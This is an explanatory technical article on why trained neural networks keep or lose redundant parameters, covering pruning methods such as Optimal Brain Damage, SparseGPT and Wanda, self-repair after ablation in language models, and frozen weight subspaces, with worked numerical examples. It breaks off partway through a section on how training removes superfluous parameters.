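# Why trained neural networks keep some redundant parameters and lose others

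## Trained networks and the kinds of redundancy in them

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training corrects these parameters in small, repeated steps until the function's outputs fit a body of data. Trained networks are usually larger than their task requires, so an engineer can delete many of their parameters and lose hardly any performance. For example, the pruning method in *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks* (2026) removed about half the parameters of several conventional networks without reducing their performance.

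A parameter is redundant if removing it, with or without adjusting the others, leaves the network's performance almost unchanged. During training, some redundant parameters shrink to zero, some become copies of one another, some stay at their initial values, and some keep large values to the end. These outcomes arise without deliberate removal, so they need separate treatment from pruning, in which an engineer or an algorithm chooses parameters to remove.

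### Parameters, loss and the training step

A network is built from neurons, or units. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. This function is often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation. Neurons that share the same inputs form a layer, and their activations are the inputs of the next layer. Each neuron therefore has input weights, which it applies to its inputs, and output weights, which neurons in the next layer apply to its activation. The weights and biases are the network's parameters.

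The loss measures how badly the network fits the data. In the notation of Evci (2018), in *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks*, it is an average over m training examples,

L(w) = (1/m) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ),

where f(xᵢ; w) is the network's output for the input xᵢ, yᵢ is the desired output, and ℓ is a penalty for the mismatch. The gradient is the list of partial derivatives ∂L/∂wᵢ, one for each parameter: how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew a little and the others stayed put. Gradient descent moves every parameter a short way against its own derivative,

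wᵢ ← wᵢ − α ∂L/∂wᵢ,

with a small positive number α, the learning rate. Computing the gradient over millions of examples at every step costs too much, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random batch of examples each time. The update is then partly random, and this random part is the gradient noise.

Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second, so parameters with small gradients take steps about as long as those with large ones. Weight decay is a separate rule that multiplies each weight by a number slightly below one at every step, regardless of the data. A later section covers its effect on redundant parameters.

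A network is overparameterised when it has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data. The smallest case has two weights and the loss

L = ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)².

The loss depends only on the sum of the weights. It is zero everywhere on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1, including at (1, 0), (½, ½) and (3, −2), so one direction in the plane of parameters is redundant. Suppose training starts at (0.3, −0.1). The sum is 0.2 and both partial derivatives equal −0.8, so a single step with a learning rate of 0.1 adds 0.08 to each weight. This step moves the weights to (0.38, −0.02) and reduces the loss from 0.32 to about 0.205.

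In real networks, the loss can depend on two weights only through their sum. This happens when two neurons in a layer have identical input weights. Both neurons then produce the same activation h, so with output weights w₁ and w₂ they together contribute (w₁ + w₂)h to the next layer.

### Idle parameters, duplicates, backups and free directions

An idle parameter has no effect on the network's outputs for the training data, so the gradient of the loss with respect to it is zero. For example, a ReLU neuron might have one input x that is always between 0 and 1, an input weight of −1 and a bias of −0.5. Its weighted input plus bias, −x − 0.5, is never above −0.5, so its activation is always zero. A small change to its input weight, bias or output weight therefore has no effect on the network's outputs.

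Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for silent neurons in OPT, a family of language models with ReLU neurons and up to 66 billion parameters. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons never activated on over 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of varied text. Almost all the silent neurons were in the first half of the network. Voita and colleagues did not determine whether these neurons can never activate or respond only to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. If they do respond to rare patterns, they may have received some gradient during training, and "idle" would be too strong a word for them.

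A duplicate neuron computes the same feature as another neuron, up to scale, like the pair with the shared activation h. Neurons with the same input weights can also cancel each other. In an example from *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026), two added neurons have the same input weights and opposite output weights, z and −z, so their contributions sum to zero for every input, however large z is. Removing both doesn't change the network's output, but it can be ruined if only one is removed.

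Backups are harder to spot. A backup contributes little while another component works and takes over when that component is gone. In a simple case, one neuron's output keeps a backup neuron below its threshold. Not every computation has a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test on four models that deleted the circuit (a group of parameters that together carry out one identifiable computation) originally found for the concept of animacy, then repeated the same search on what was left. The second search found almost nothing, though it could have missed a backup spread thinly over a great many connections.

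Other parameters have a very small effect on the loss, even though their values can be large. For example, the two-weight loss would gain the term ½ · 0.0001 · (w₃ − 1)² if a third weight, w₃, multiplied an input that is nearly always close to zero. The best value of w₃ is 1, as large as the sum of the other two weights, yet deleting it raises the loss by only 0.00005.

Symmetry creates a different kind of redundancy. Because ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z) for any positive c, a bias-free neuron with input weight 2 and output weight 3 computes the same function as one with input weight 6 and output weight 1. Neither weight can be removed, since the neuron would contribute nothing without both. The redundancy is a direction in parameter space, along which one weight grows and the other shrinks without changing the function.

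*Interfaces and Modules* (2026) separates universal symmetries, which preserve the network's function at every setting of the parameters, from accidental equivalences, which preserve it only at particular settings. Rescaling a ReLU neuron and reordering the neurons in a layer are both universal symmetries, and reordering gives a layer of n neurons n! equivalent arrangements. Shifting output weight between two duplicate neurons is an accidental equivalence, because it preserves the function only while their input weights match. Universal symmetries exist from the first training step, but this equivalence appears only if something makes the two neurons' input weights the same.

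### What "redundant" depends on

The same parameter can be redundant on one set of data and necessary on another. The idle neuron above becomes active when it receives an input of −2. *Drop-Then-Recovery* (2026) examined OpenVLA-OFT, a model that controls a robot from images and written instructions. Dropping every second block of its language component removed 44.5% of all parameters, and the robot's success rate was 98.3%, compared with 95.0% for the intact model. Dropping every second block of the vision component removed only 3.6% of the parameters, but success fell to 83.9%. The robot's tasks may need little of the language component, but these results don't show how much of it a conversation would need.

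A neuron's inactivity on a single example is even weaker evidence that it is redundant. In a test of factual knowledge reported in *Sharing Matters* (2024), under 10% of the inactive neurons stayed inactive on every example.

Parts that seem dispensable when removed one at a time can also turn out to matter when removed together. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found six neurons, spread over six layers of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". Switching off any one of them did almost no damage, but switching off all six changed the predictions after "an" substantially, with a median KL divergence of 4.99. KL divergence measures the difference between two probability distributions and is zero when they agree. Switching off six random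 neurons barely changed most predictions. Shilov and colleagues describe the six neurons they found as a redundant vote.

Whether a parameter is redundant also depends on whether the remaining parameters can adjust. At (½, ½) in the two-weight example, deleting w₁ raises the loss from zero to 0.125, and further training of w₂ brings it back to zero, so each weight is redundant only if the other can be retrained. At (1, 0), deleting w₂ leaves the loss unchanged even without retraining. At (3, −2), deleting w₁ alone gives a loss of 4.5, nine times the loss from deleting both weights, although retraining w₂ would still bring it back to zero.

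### The study of frivolous units

Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019), in *Frivolous Units*, gave an early systematic count of redundancy in trained networks. Their starting point was a puzzle about width. A network with more neurons per layer has more room to memorise accidents of its training data, yet wide networks usually do as well on new data as narrow ones, or better. They trained image classifiers of several architectures, and small networks with one hidden layer on synthetic data, at widths from a quarter of the standard size to four times that size. (For one large architecture, Inception-v3, they could widen only a single layer beyond the standard.)

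Casper and colleagues then counted two kinds of "frivolous" unit. Prunable units can be removed without much change in the network's output. To measure them, they switched off random sets of units, without adjusting the rest of the network, and recorded what share could be removed before 20% of the test examples received a different label. That threshold is lenient, but they saw similar trends at others. They called the second kind redundant, in a narrower sense than the one used here, meaning that a unit's activations across the data are a linear combination of those of other units in its layer. To count these, they estimated how many independent directions account for 95% of the variance in a layer's activity and subtracted that from the number of units. A thinner layer could replace the original, but only if its output weights were refitted.

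A neuron can be prunable or linearly dependent without being both. If two duplicate neurons have output weights 1 and 0, the second is both prunable and linearly dependent. If their output weights are 3 and −2, the neurons are still linearly dependent, but neither is prunable. A neuron with a unique activity pattern and an output weight of zero is prunable but not dependent on any other.

The gain g, used to compare widths, is the factor by which the number of frivolous units grows when the width doubles. A symmetry argument gives g = 2 on average for untrained random networks, so a gain above 2 suggests an effect of training. In trained networks the gain stayed above 2 for both kinds of frivolous unit, except for linear dependence in Inception-v3 and for prunability in ResNet56, a deep image classifier, when it was trained on randomly labeled images. The number of non-frivolous units also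 grew, but by less than a factor of two each time the width doubled.

Architecture and initial weights made a clear difference. In AlexNet, an older image classifier, changing only the variance of the initial weights shifted the balance between the two kinds of redundancy. Where prunable units increased faster with width, linearly dependent ones increased more slowly. In the small networks with 10,000-dimensional inputs, the smallest initial weights produced the most linear dependence, whereas with 10-dimensional inputs the initial scale hardly mattered. The optimiser had some influence on the small networks, and SGD without momentum (carrying over part of the previous step) produced the most linear dependence. Batch size and learning rate had no discernible effect on the trends. Weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training, had only modest effects. Frivolous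 units also increased in networks that had memorised random labels, so their increase doesn't show that a network has found a rule that holds for new data.

These counts, taken at the end of training, show that surplus width goes largely into units the network could do without, but they don't show how the units became redundant. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (2021), Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues kept random subsets of the neurons in the last hidden layer and switched off the rest, without retraining. In a wide network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, about 100 of the 512 neurons were enough to classify the training set almost perfectly. Beyond such a critical size, the excess test error fell as one over the square root of the number of neurons kept, just as the error of an average falls as independent measurements are added.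 Doimo and colleagues concluded that the layer had split into "clones", groups of neurons with the same information and independent noise.

Clones appeared only with weight decay and only once the training error had reached zero. A ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, had no clones, even with 8,192 neurons in its last hidden layer; it still misclassified about 8% of its training images. Weight decay had only a modest effect in the earlier study, but that study measured redundancy differently. A layer can contain many linearly dependent units, with 5% of the variance unexplained, and still be far from holding several complete copies of its content.

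### Which of the many solutions

Surplus neurons turn isolated solutions into continuous families of solutions. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) shows this for two-layer networks in which the smallest network with zero loss has only one solution, apart from reordering its neurons. If a network has h more neurons than that minimum, its zero-loss parameter settings form a connected set of flat pieces, each with at least h dimensions. The line w₁ + w₂ = 1 is a one-dimensional example of such a piece.

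The data do not determine a single point in such a set, but an extra criterion can. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) shows this for networks with one hidden layer. Under certain conditions, choosing the parameters with the smallest sum of squares removes neurons that cancel each other out and gives each remaining feature a weight fixed by its contribution to the function. In the two-weight example, the same criterion gives (½, ½). Plain gradient descent on the loss does not include this criterion.

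Many parameter settings fit the training data equally well, so the question is which of them training reaches, and why. For the run that began at (0.3, −0.1), the question is whether the weights end at (1, 0), where one of them is zero, at (½, ½), where they are equal copies, or elsewhere on the line.

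## How pruning measures what a network can do without

Pruning sets some of a trained network's weights to zero, and the rise in the loss shows how much the network depended on them. Testing every weight this way is slow because each test needs another pass over the data, and testing every combination is impossible. Pruning methods therefore estimate how much removing a given weight would raise the loss, an estimate called the weight's saliency.

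### Estimating the cost from curvature

In 1989, Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, derived a saliency from the shape of the loss around the trained weights. If each weight wᵢ changes by a small amount δwᵢ, a Taylor series gives the change in the loss:

δL = Σᵢ gᵢ δwᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Hᵢᵢ δwᵢ² + ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Hᵢⱼ δwᵢ δwⱼ + higher-order terms.

Here gᵢ is the gradient for weight i, and H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives. Its diagonal entry Hᵢᵢ is the curvature of the loss along weight i, and Hᵢⱼ is how much the gradient for weight i changes as weight j changes.

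Three approximations shorten the formula. If training has converged, the gradient is zero and the first sum vanishes. If the costs of deleting several weights simply add up, the terms that mix two weights drop out. If the loss is nearly quadratic, the higher-order terms are negligible. Deleting weight i means δwᵢ = −wᵢ, so what remains is

saliency of wᵢ = ½ Hᵢᵢ wᵢ².

In the two-weight example, with L = ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)², every entry of H is 1. At (½, ½) each weight has a saliency of ½ · 1 · ¼ = 0.125, which is exactly how much the loss rises when that weight alone is deleted. Deleting both weights raises the loss by 0.5, but their saliencies add up to only 0.25. At (3, −2) the saliencies overestimate the increase, since they add up to 4.5 + 2 = 6.5 but deleting both weights raises the loss by only 0.5. Adding the saliencies omits the term H₁₂w₁w₂, which equals 0.25 at (½, ½) and −6 at (3,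 −2).

The estimate can also fail for a single weight, because curvature describes only the effect of small changes and deleting a weight can be a large one. For example, a ReLU neuron with an input between 0 and 1, an input weight of 1 and a bias of −2 always outputs zero, so its bias has zero saliency, but deleting the bias activates the neuron for any positive input.

Le Cun and colleagues tested the method on a network with 2,578 parameters that read handwritten digits. Deleting parameters in order of saliency raised the loss much less than deleting the smallest ones first, and random deletion raised it so much that its curve would not fit on the same graph. The predicted loss matched the actual loss until about 800 parameters (30%) were gone, after which the terms the method neglects became too large. With retraining after deletion, they could remove about 1,500 parameters (60%) with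 almost no change in performance on the training or test data.

### Letting the remaining weights adjust

Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the mixed terms and allowed every other weight to move when one is deleted. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, looks for the change δw that minimises ½ δwᵀHδw while bringing weight i to zero, so that δwᵢ = −wᵢ. A Lagrange multiplier λ turns this into the condition Hδw + λeᵢ = 0, where eᵢ is the vector with a one in position i and zeros elsewhere. Solving it and choosing λ to satisfy the constraint gives

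δw = −(wᵢ / [H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ) H⁻¹eᵢ, with saliency wᵢ² / (2[H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ).

This saliency is never larger than ½Hᵢᵢwᵢ², because the minimisation can leave the other weights unchanged. The two are equal if H is diagonal.

The Hessian in the two-weight example has a flat direction and therefore no inverse, so Hassibi and Stork's method adds a small constant α, between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴, to each diagonal entry. At (½, ½), the saliency of w₁ is then about α/4, at most 0.000025, and the formula for δw moves w₂ from ½ to almost exactly 1. Removing one weight thus increases the error by 0.125 if the other stays fixed, but by almost nothing if the other is adjusted.

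The smallest experiment in the Optimal Brain Surgeon paper shows that the choice of which weight to remove can matter even when the network is retrained afterwards. The experiment used a network with nine weights, trained on exclusive-or, a task where the output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Optimal Brain Damage, Optimal Brain Surgeon and magnitude pruning, which removes the weight closest to zero, each picked a different weight. Only the network pruned by Optimal Brain Surgeon could still solve the task, and retraining the other two with gradient descent could not fix them.

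Hassibi and Stork pruned networks trained with weight decay on three larger logic tasks, the MONK's problems. They cut the networks from 58 weights to 14, from 39 to 15, and from 39 to 4, while keeping the same accuracy.

### When small weights are the unimportant ones

Magnitude pruning ranks weights by absolute value and deletes the smallest, so it needs no derivatives. This ranking matches the one given by ½Hᵢᵢwᵢ² when the curvature Hᵢᵢ is the same for all weights. In a neuron that computes Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ, with a squared error on that sum, the curvature for wⱼ is the average of xⱼ². Weight size therefore tracks importance when the inputs are about equally large, and does so more reliably when they are also uncorrelated, because then no other weight can compensate for the deleted one.

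Magnitude pruning can rank weights wrongly when their inputs differ in size. In the earlier example with a third weight, at (½, ½, 1), it would delete w₁ or w₂ first and raise the loss by 0.125, although deleting w₃ would raise it by only 0.00005.

Weight sizes also depend on arbitrary choices of scale. The earlier ReLU neuron computes the same function with weights of 2 and 3 as with weights of 6 and 1, but a magnitude threshold of 1.5 would delete the output weight only in the second version. The curvature saliency is the same in both versions because multiplying a weight by c divides its curvature by c².

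Magnitude pruning still works well in many smaller networks, especially when followed by retraining. In iterative pruning, engineers prune and retrain repeatedly, sometimes resetting the surviving weights to earlier values (see the lottery-ticket experiments). Large language models are harder to prune this way because retraining them takes a lot of compute and their inputs differ greatly in scale.

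### SparseGPT and Wanda

*SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) applies the Optimal Brain Surgeon formula to one layer at a time. It tries to preserve the layer's output on a sample of text, rather than the loss of the whole model. For a neuron with input weights w, it looks for sparse weights ŵ that make ‖wX − ŵX‖² small, where the matrix X holds the layer's inputs for the sample. This error is exactly quadratic in ŵ, with a Hessian proportional to XXᵀ, so the formula involves no Taylor approximation.

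The method first runs 128 passages of web text, each 2,048 tokens long, through the model. For each layer, it computes H = XXᵀ from the layer's inputs X, adds a small constant to the diagonal, and inverts the result. It then works through the weight matrix from left to right. In each block of 128 columns, it chooses the weights with the lowest wᵢ²/[H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ, up to the target sparsity. When it reaches a chosen weight, it sets it to zero and compensates by changing only the weights further right in the same row.

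The fixed order saves most of the computation. All neurons in a layer have the same inputs and so start with the same Hessian, but once they have lost different weights, each would need its own inverse. SparseGPT adjusts only weights to the right of the one it deletes, so it can use a single sequence of inverses for every row. This leaves fewer weights to compensate for each deletion. Suppose two neighbouring inputs are identical and both have weight ½. The method can delete the left weight and raise the right one to 1, but if it deleted the right weight, it could no longer adjust the left one. The saliency score accounts for this restriction, so the method would delete the left weight.

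Frantar and Alistarh pruned OPT, the model family in which Voita and colleagues found the silent neurons, to 50% sparsity without retraining. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better.

| OPT model size | Intact | Magnitude pruning, 50% | SparseGPT, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 27.66 | 193 | 36.85 |
| 1.3 billion | 14.62 | about 17,000 | 17.46 |
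| 2.7 billion | 12.47 | 265 | 13.48 |
| 13 billion | 10.13 | about 12,000 | 11.17 |
| 66 billion | 9.34 | about 4,200 | 9.32 |
| 175 billion | 8.35 | about 43,000 | 8.21 |

In the largest model, magnitude pruning could remove only about 10% of the weights before performance dropped significantly, whereas SparseGPT could remove up to 60% with a similar drop. The intact model averaged 70.29% accuracy on five tests of language and reasoning. With half the weights removed, the average was 70.52% for SparseGPT and 31.10% for magnitude pruning. SparseGPT's small improvements in perplexity and accuracy over the intact model don't mean that the deleted weights were harmful, since the perplexity gain seemed specific to the dataset and the accuracy scores were noisy.

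The positions of the zeros matter too. When Frantar and Alistarh required two zeros in every group of four weights, a pattern some hardware can exploit, the largest model's perplexity rose to 8.74. Later layers were more sensitive to this kind of pruning than earlier ones, which fits the concentration of silent neurons in the first half of OPT.

Wanda (pruning by weights and activations), from Sun and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, is simpler. It passes a small sample of text through the model and records the norm of each input feature, ‖xⱼ‖₂, the square root of its summed squares. Each weight's score is

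|wᵢⱼ| · ‖xⱼ‖₂,

and for each output neuron separately, Wanda deletes the weights with the lowest scores. The remaining weights keep their values. Squaring the score and halving it gives the Optimal Brain Damage saliency for the layer's output error, so within one neuron the two produce the same ranking.

*Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) explains that the activation norm matters in large language models because a few input features are far larger than the rest. Wanda gives a weight of 0.1 on an input with norm 100 a score of 10, five times the score of a weight of 1 on an input with norm 2. Magnitude pruning would delete the smaller weight, which is the more useful one. When two identical inputs each have a weight of ½, however, Wanda gives both weights the same score and cannot raise one to compensate for deleting the other.

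*Bielik-Minitron-7B* describes Wanda as competitive with SparseGPT and far better than magnitude pruning, and *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) ranks the methods the same way. The OPT figures date from 2023 and concern models from 2022. They show how much the choice of method matters, but they are a poor guide to how many weights a 2026 model could lose.

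### Model size and the amount of training data

Larger OPT models lost less accuracy than smaller ones when pruning removed half their weights. Frantar and Alistarh suspected overparameterisation but did not investigate the cause. The amount of training data may be part of the reason. Within a family trained on the same text, a larger model has less text per parameter, so comparing models of different sizes doesn't separate the effect of size from that of this ratio.

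The Hessian gives a reason to expect more data to make pruning harder. For a network that fits its data closely, Hassibi and Stork approximate H as an average of terms XXᵀ, one per training example, where X now holds the derivatives of the network's output with respect to the weights. A direction in weight space is flat only if it is flat for every example. At fixed weights, adding an example can remove flat directions but cannot create them. If the network has a single output and more weights than training examples, some flat directions must remain.

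This argument is inconclusive for real models, because training on more data also produces different weights, and a new example may repeat what earlier ones already required. A direct test would be to train the same architecture on different amounts of text and prune each version with the same method. The OPT results are no substitute for that test, so they don't establish whether more data made newer models harder to prune.

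### Backups and the limits of single removals

A saliency describes one removal from an intact network, so it can miss a backup. Take an input s ≥ 0 and two units,

h₁ = s, h₂ = ReLU(s − h₁),

with output h₁ + h₂. In the intact network h₁ equals s and h₂ is zero, so the output is s. Removing h₂ changes nothing. If h₁ is removed, h₂ becomes ReLU(s) = s, and the output is still s. Removing both reduces the output to zero.

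The result of pruning also depends on whether it removes whole units or individual weights. Deleting the whole unit h₁ does no harm, but deleting only its connection to the output ruins the network's performance, because h₁ still holds h₂ at zero while contributing nothing itself. A method that tests one weight at a time would therefore rate that connection as essential.

Evidence for backups in language models comes from transformers, the architecture that nearly all of them use. A transformer layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which consists of ordinary neurons. Each component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this total into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. A component's direct effect is what its output adds to a logit,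 excluding its influence on later components. Researchers test a component by ablating it, which means replacing its output, often with its output on unrelated text.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) recounts an early case of self-repair in GPT-2 small. In the task, a sentence mentions two people and repeats one name, and the model has to supply the other. Certain "name mover" heads normally copy the correct name to the output. When researchers ablated them, "backup name mover" heads in later layers copied it instead.

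In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) examined a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts that ask for facts. They ablated whole attention layers, one at a time. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the correct token. Across the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later components restored about 70% of the lost logit.

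Only part of this recovery came from other attention layers. In the intact model, late MLPs reduced the logit of the most likely token, and they reduced it less when an attention layer that promoted the token was removed. By layer 23 of 32, this effect accounted for almost all of the compensation. Rushing and Nanda give an example in which one component adds x to a logit, which causes a later one to subtract 0.7x. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x, even though no spare component has replaced the first.

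### How much of the recovery is normalisation

Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads in several models, including Pythia-1B, on text from the models' training distribution. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is ablated and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the correct token's logit rose when the head was ablated.

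Part of the recovery needs no response from any head or neuron. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to its size, a step called LayerNorm. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the new factor S′ is lower and everything that remains is scaled up. If nothing else changes,

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE,

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. With a logit of 10, a head that contributed 0.5 and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The 2% rescaling alone hides more than a third of the loss.

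On the tokens where each head had its largest direct effect, LayerNorm restored around 30% of that effect on average in many layers. Rushing and Nanda limited each token's value to between 0 and 100% because the raw fractions were sometimes extreme, and they treat the result as a rough indication. The 30% is a share of the head's direct effect, not of the recovery. Replacing a head's output with zeros can produce more apparent repair than replacing it with output from other text, because zeros can shrink the residual stream more.

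The rest came from later heads and neurons. In Llama-7B, for instance, the most active repairing neuron in the last MLP restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. Many of the repairing neurons had been counteracting the head before it was removed, as in the example with 0.7x.

### Selected by training or a by-product

A trained model never loses an attention head in normal use, so the benefit of a backup is unclear. One early explanation was dropout, which trains networks to work with units missing. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it. They conjecture that gradient descent may occasionally break a component, and that this "natural dropout" would favour networks that can work without that component.

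In the two-unit example, h₂ is always zero while h₁ works, so the loss gives no gradient to h₂'s output weight. This makes direct selection harder to explain, because training cannot maintain a backup for how it performs in a failure that never occurs. A lasting backup probably has some other use or is a side effect of something else that training maintains.

GPT-2's backup heads are also useful when the main heads are intact, since they sometimes move names on more general text. Rushing and Nanda also describe an experiment in which the backup heads started moving names when given the residual stream that the main heads normally receive. This fits what they call the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer reduces the error left by the layers before it. Under this hypothesis, a later head does a task only when an earlier head with the same ability hasn't already done it. The hypothesis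 doesn't cover everything. For example, heads that look up the previous token seem to have no such backup, though Rushing and Nanda offer this only as an informal observation.

Later layers also correct earlier ones in an undamaged network. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream in seven families of language models. In five families, each layer's contribution tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would mean exactly opposite directions). Doubling a layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing the contribution could make the next layer push in the same direction as the missing one, especially in early layers, which resembles self-repair.

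In the OLMo models, whose training checkpoints are public, this correction was absent early in training, appeared during pretraining and then grew stronger despite weight decay. It operates on ordinary text, so the loss can shape it directly even if no component ever fails. The same mechanism could then produce the compensation seen after an ablation. Patrawala and colleagues caution that removing a whole layer puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that the compensation may have a different source.

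The correction cannot explain every backup, because GPT-2, where the backup name movers were found, was one of the two model families without it. The by-product account still has more support than direct selection, because normalisation, reduced opposition and heads with other uses all produce recovery without a reward for surviving damage. None of these studies trained otherwise identical models with and without component failures to settle the question.

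### What a pruning ratio leaves open

A pruning ratio is the share of weights that a particular method can remove with an acceptable loss of performance. A high ratio means that a sparse network with similar performance exists close to the trained one, or can be reached from it by adjusting the remaining weights. The ratio doesn't show whether training had already begun to remove the deleted weights. When a pair of weights is (½, ½), (1, 0) or (3, −2), Optimal Brain Surgeon can delete one of them with almost no loss of performance, so the ratio is 50% each time. Yet training would have left two equal copies in the first case, a weight of zero in the second, and two large weights that partly cancel in the third.

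Chao, Wang and colleagues, in *Directional Pruning of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), show a similar gap in a real network. They looked for sparse solutions along the flat directions of the loss. From (3, −2), for example, both weights can shrink along the line w₁ + w₂ = 1 to (1, 0) without raising the loss. Their algorithm approximates this by pulling weights towards zero during training. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes, it produced a classifier with 76.81% test accuracy and only 9.7% of its weights nonzero. Ordinary SGD reached 76.6% with no weight at zero. A path of low training loss connected the two solutions, so SGD had stopped in the same valley as a much sparser network.

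A low ratio is equally ambiguous. Magnitude pruning reached its limit at 10% of the weights in the largest OPT model, but SparseGPT removed up to 60% of the same weights, so the lower limit reflected the method more than the model. The sample of text can also affect the result, as it can in any test of redundancy.

Finding out how training changed the removed weights requires comparing their values after training, but before pruning, with their initial values. A weight near zero may have shrunk during training or started there. A large weight may cancel another weight, or it may be part of a duplicate or of a backup that is inactive on the sample.

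## Why the training loss alone does not remove idle parameters

An idle parameter has a zero gradient, so gradient descent leaves it at its current value, whether that is 0.001 or 50. The training loss is the same whether the parameter is kept or deleted.

The training loss alone also does not remove redundant combinations of parameters that each have an effect. In the two-weight example, L = ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)², both partial derivatives equal w₁ + w₂ − 1, so each step adds the same amount to both weights and preserves their difference. From (0.9, −0.3), the sum rises from 0.6 to 1 while the difference stays at 1.2, so the weights end at (1.1, −0.1), where the second weight cancels part of the first. The point (1, 0) would fit the data equally well with one weight fewer, but training cannot reach it from this start because its weights differ by 1. The run that began at (0.3, −0.1) ends at (0.7,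 0.3), since its difference was 0.4. Adam also preserves the difference, because two weights with identical gradients at every step get identical updates.

### The part of the weights that never changes

*Theory of Deep Learning III* (2018) gives the general form of this result for linear networks. If the output is z = w · x, the gradient for one example is (∂ℓ/∂z) x, a multiple of the input, so every update is a combination of training inputs, whatever the loss function. If a direction v is at right angles to all the training inputs, training does not change v · w. In the two-weight example, both weights receive the same input, so v = (1, −1) and v · w is the difference w₁ − w₂. If the weights start with no component in such directions, gradient descent reaches the solution with the smallest sum of squares, which is (½, ½) in the example.

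*High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (Advani and Saxe, 2017) calls these directions a frozen subspace. The initial weights in this subspace can increase the network's error on new data. For example, if an input is zero in every training example, a weight of 0.3 on it stays at 0.3, and adds 0.3 to the output when that input is 1 in a new example. In the experiments of *Minnorm training* (2018), the test error of ordinary gradient descent depended on the size of the initial weights. An algorithm that also minimises the norm of the weights avoided this dependence, and eventually did as well as a linear model with no weights in the frozen subspace. *Deep Linear Networks can Benignly Overfit when Shallow Ones Do* (2022) proves that the first layer of a deep linear network also has a frozen part.

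In a nonlinear network, the output weights of a silent neuron are idle in the same way. The training procedure in *The staircase property* (2021) brings such weights to zero only because it adds a penalty to the loss and then rounds small weights down.

A neuron whose output weight is zero also contributes nothing to the network's output, but it is not idle if its activation is positive. The gradient for the output weight is then the error times the activation, so the next step can make the neuron useful. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) contrasts a network of such neurons with one in which every ReLU neuron is inactive. Both networks output zero for every input, but gradient descent can change only the first.

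Neurons with small but nonzero gradients can also stay nearly idle, depending on the optimiser. In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) studied the optimiser Muon, which many developers now use for large language models. Muon treats a layer's averaged gradient as a matrix with one row per neuron and sets all its singular values to one. If a neuron's row has a norm of at most ε, its rescaled row has a norm of at most ε/σ, where σ is the smallest singular value of the original matrix. Neurons with very small gradients therefore get small updates, continue to contribute little and get small gradients again.

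Dewulf and colleagues looked for such neurons in two published models trained with Muon. In Rnj-1, which has 8.3 billion parameters, about 5,630 of the 524,288 MLP neurons (1.1%) had hardly any gradient or activity, and almost all of them were the same neurons on web text, code and mathematics. In Laguna-XS.2, the share was about 28% in the first layer. They call this check preliminary because they measured gradients only after training. They also trained their own 1.1-billion-parameter model with an optimiser that gives these neurons updates of equal size. It scored 9.1 points higher than the Muon version on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The nearly idle neurons were probably wasted capacity, although the two optimisers may also differ in other effects.

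### Four ways to incur a cost

A superfluous parameter changes or disappears during training only if something makes it costly, and there are four ways this can happen.

A parameter that does nothing useful can still interfere with useful outputs. Suppose a neuron adds ε · r(x) to the output, where r(x) is unrelated to the network's remaining error. With a squared loss, this raises the loss by ½ε² times the average of r², so each step of gradient descent multiplies ε by 1 − α · avg(r²), where α is the learning rate. If r is 1 on one example in a hundred and 0 elsewhere, and α is 0.1, ε halves in about 700 steps. The training loss removes this parameter's effect because the parameter isn't idle, since changing it changes the loss.

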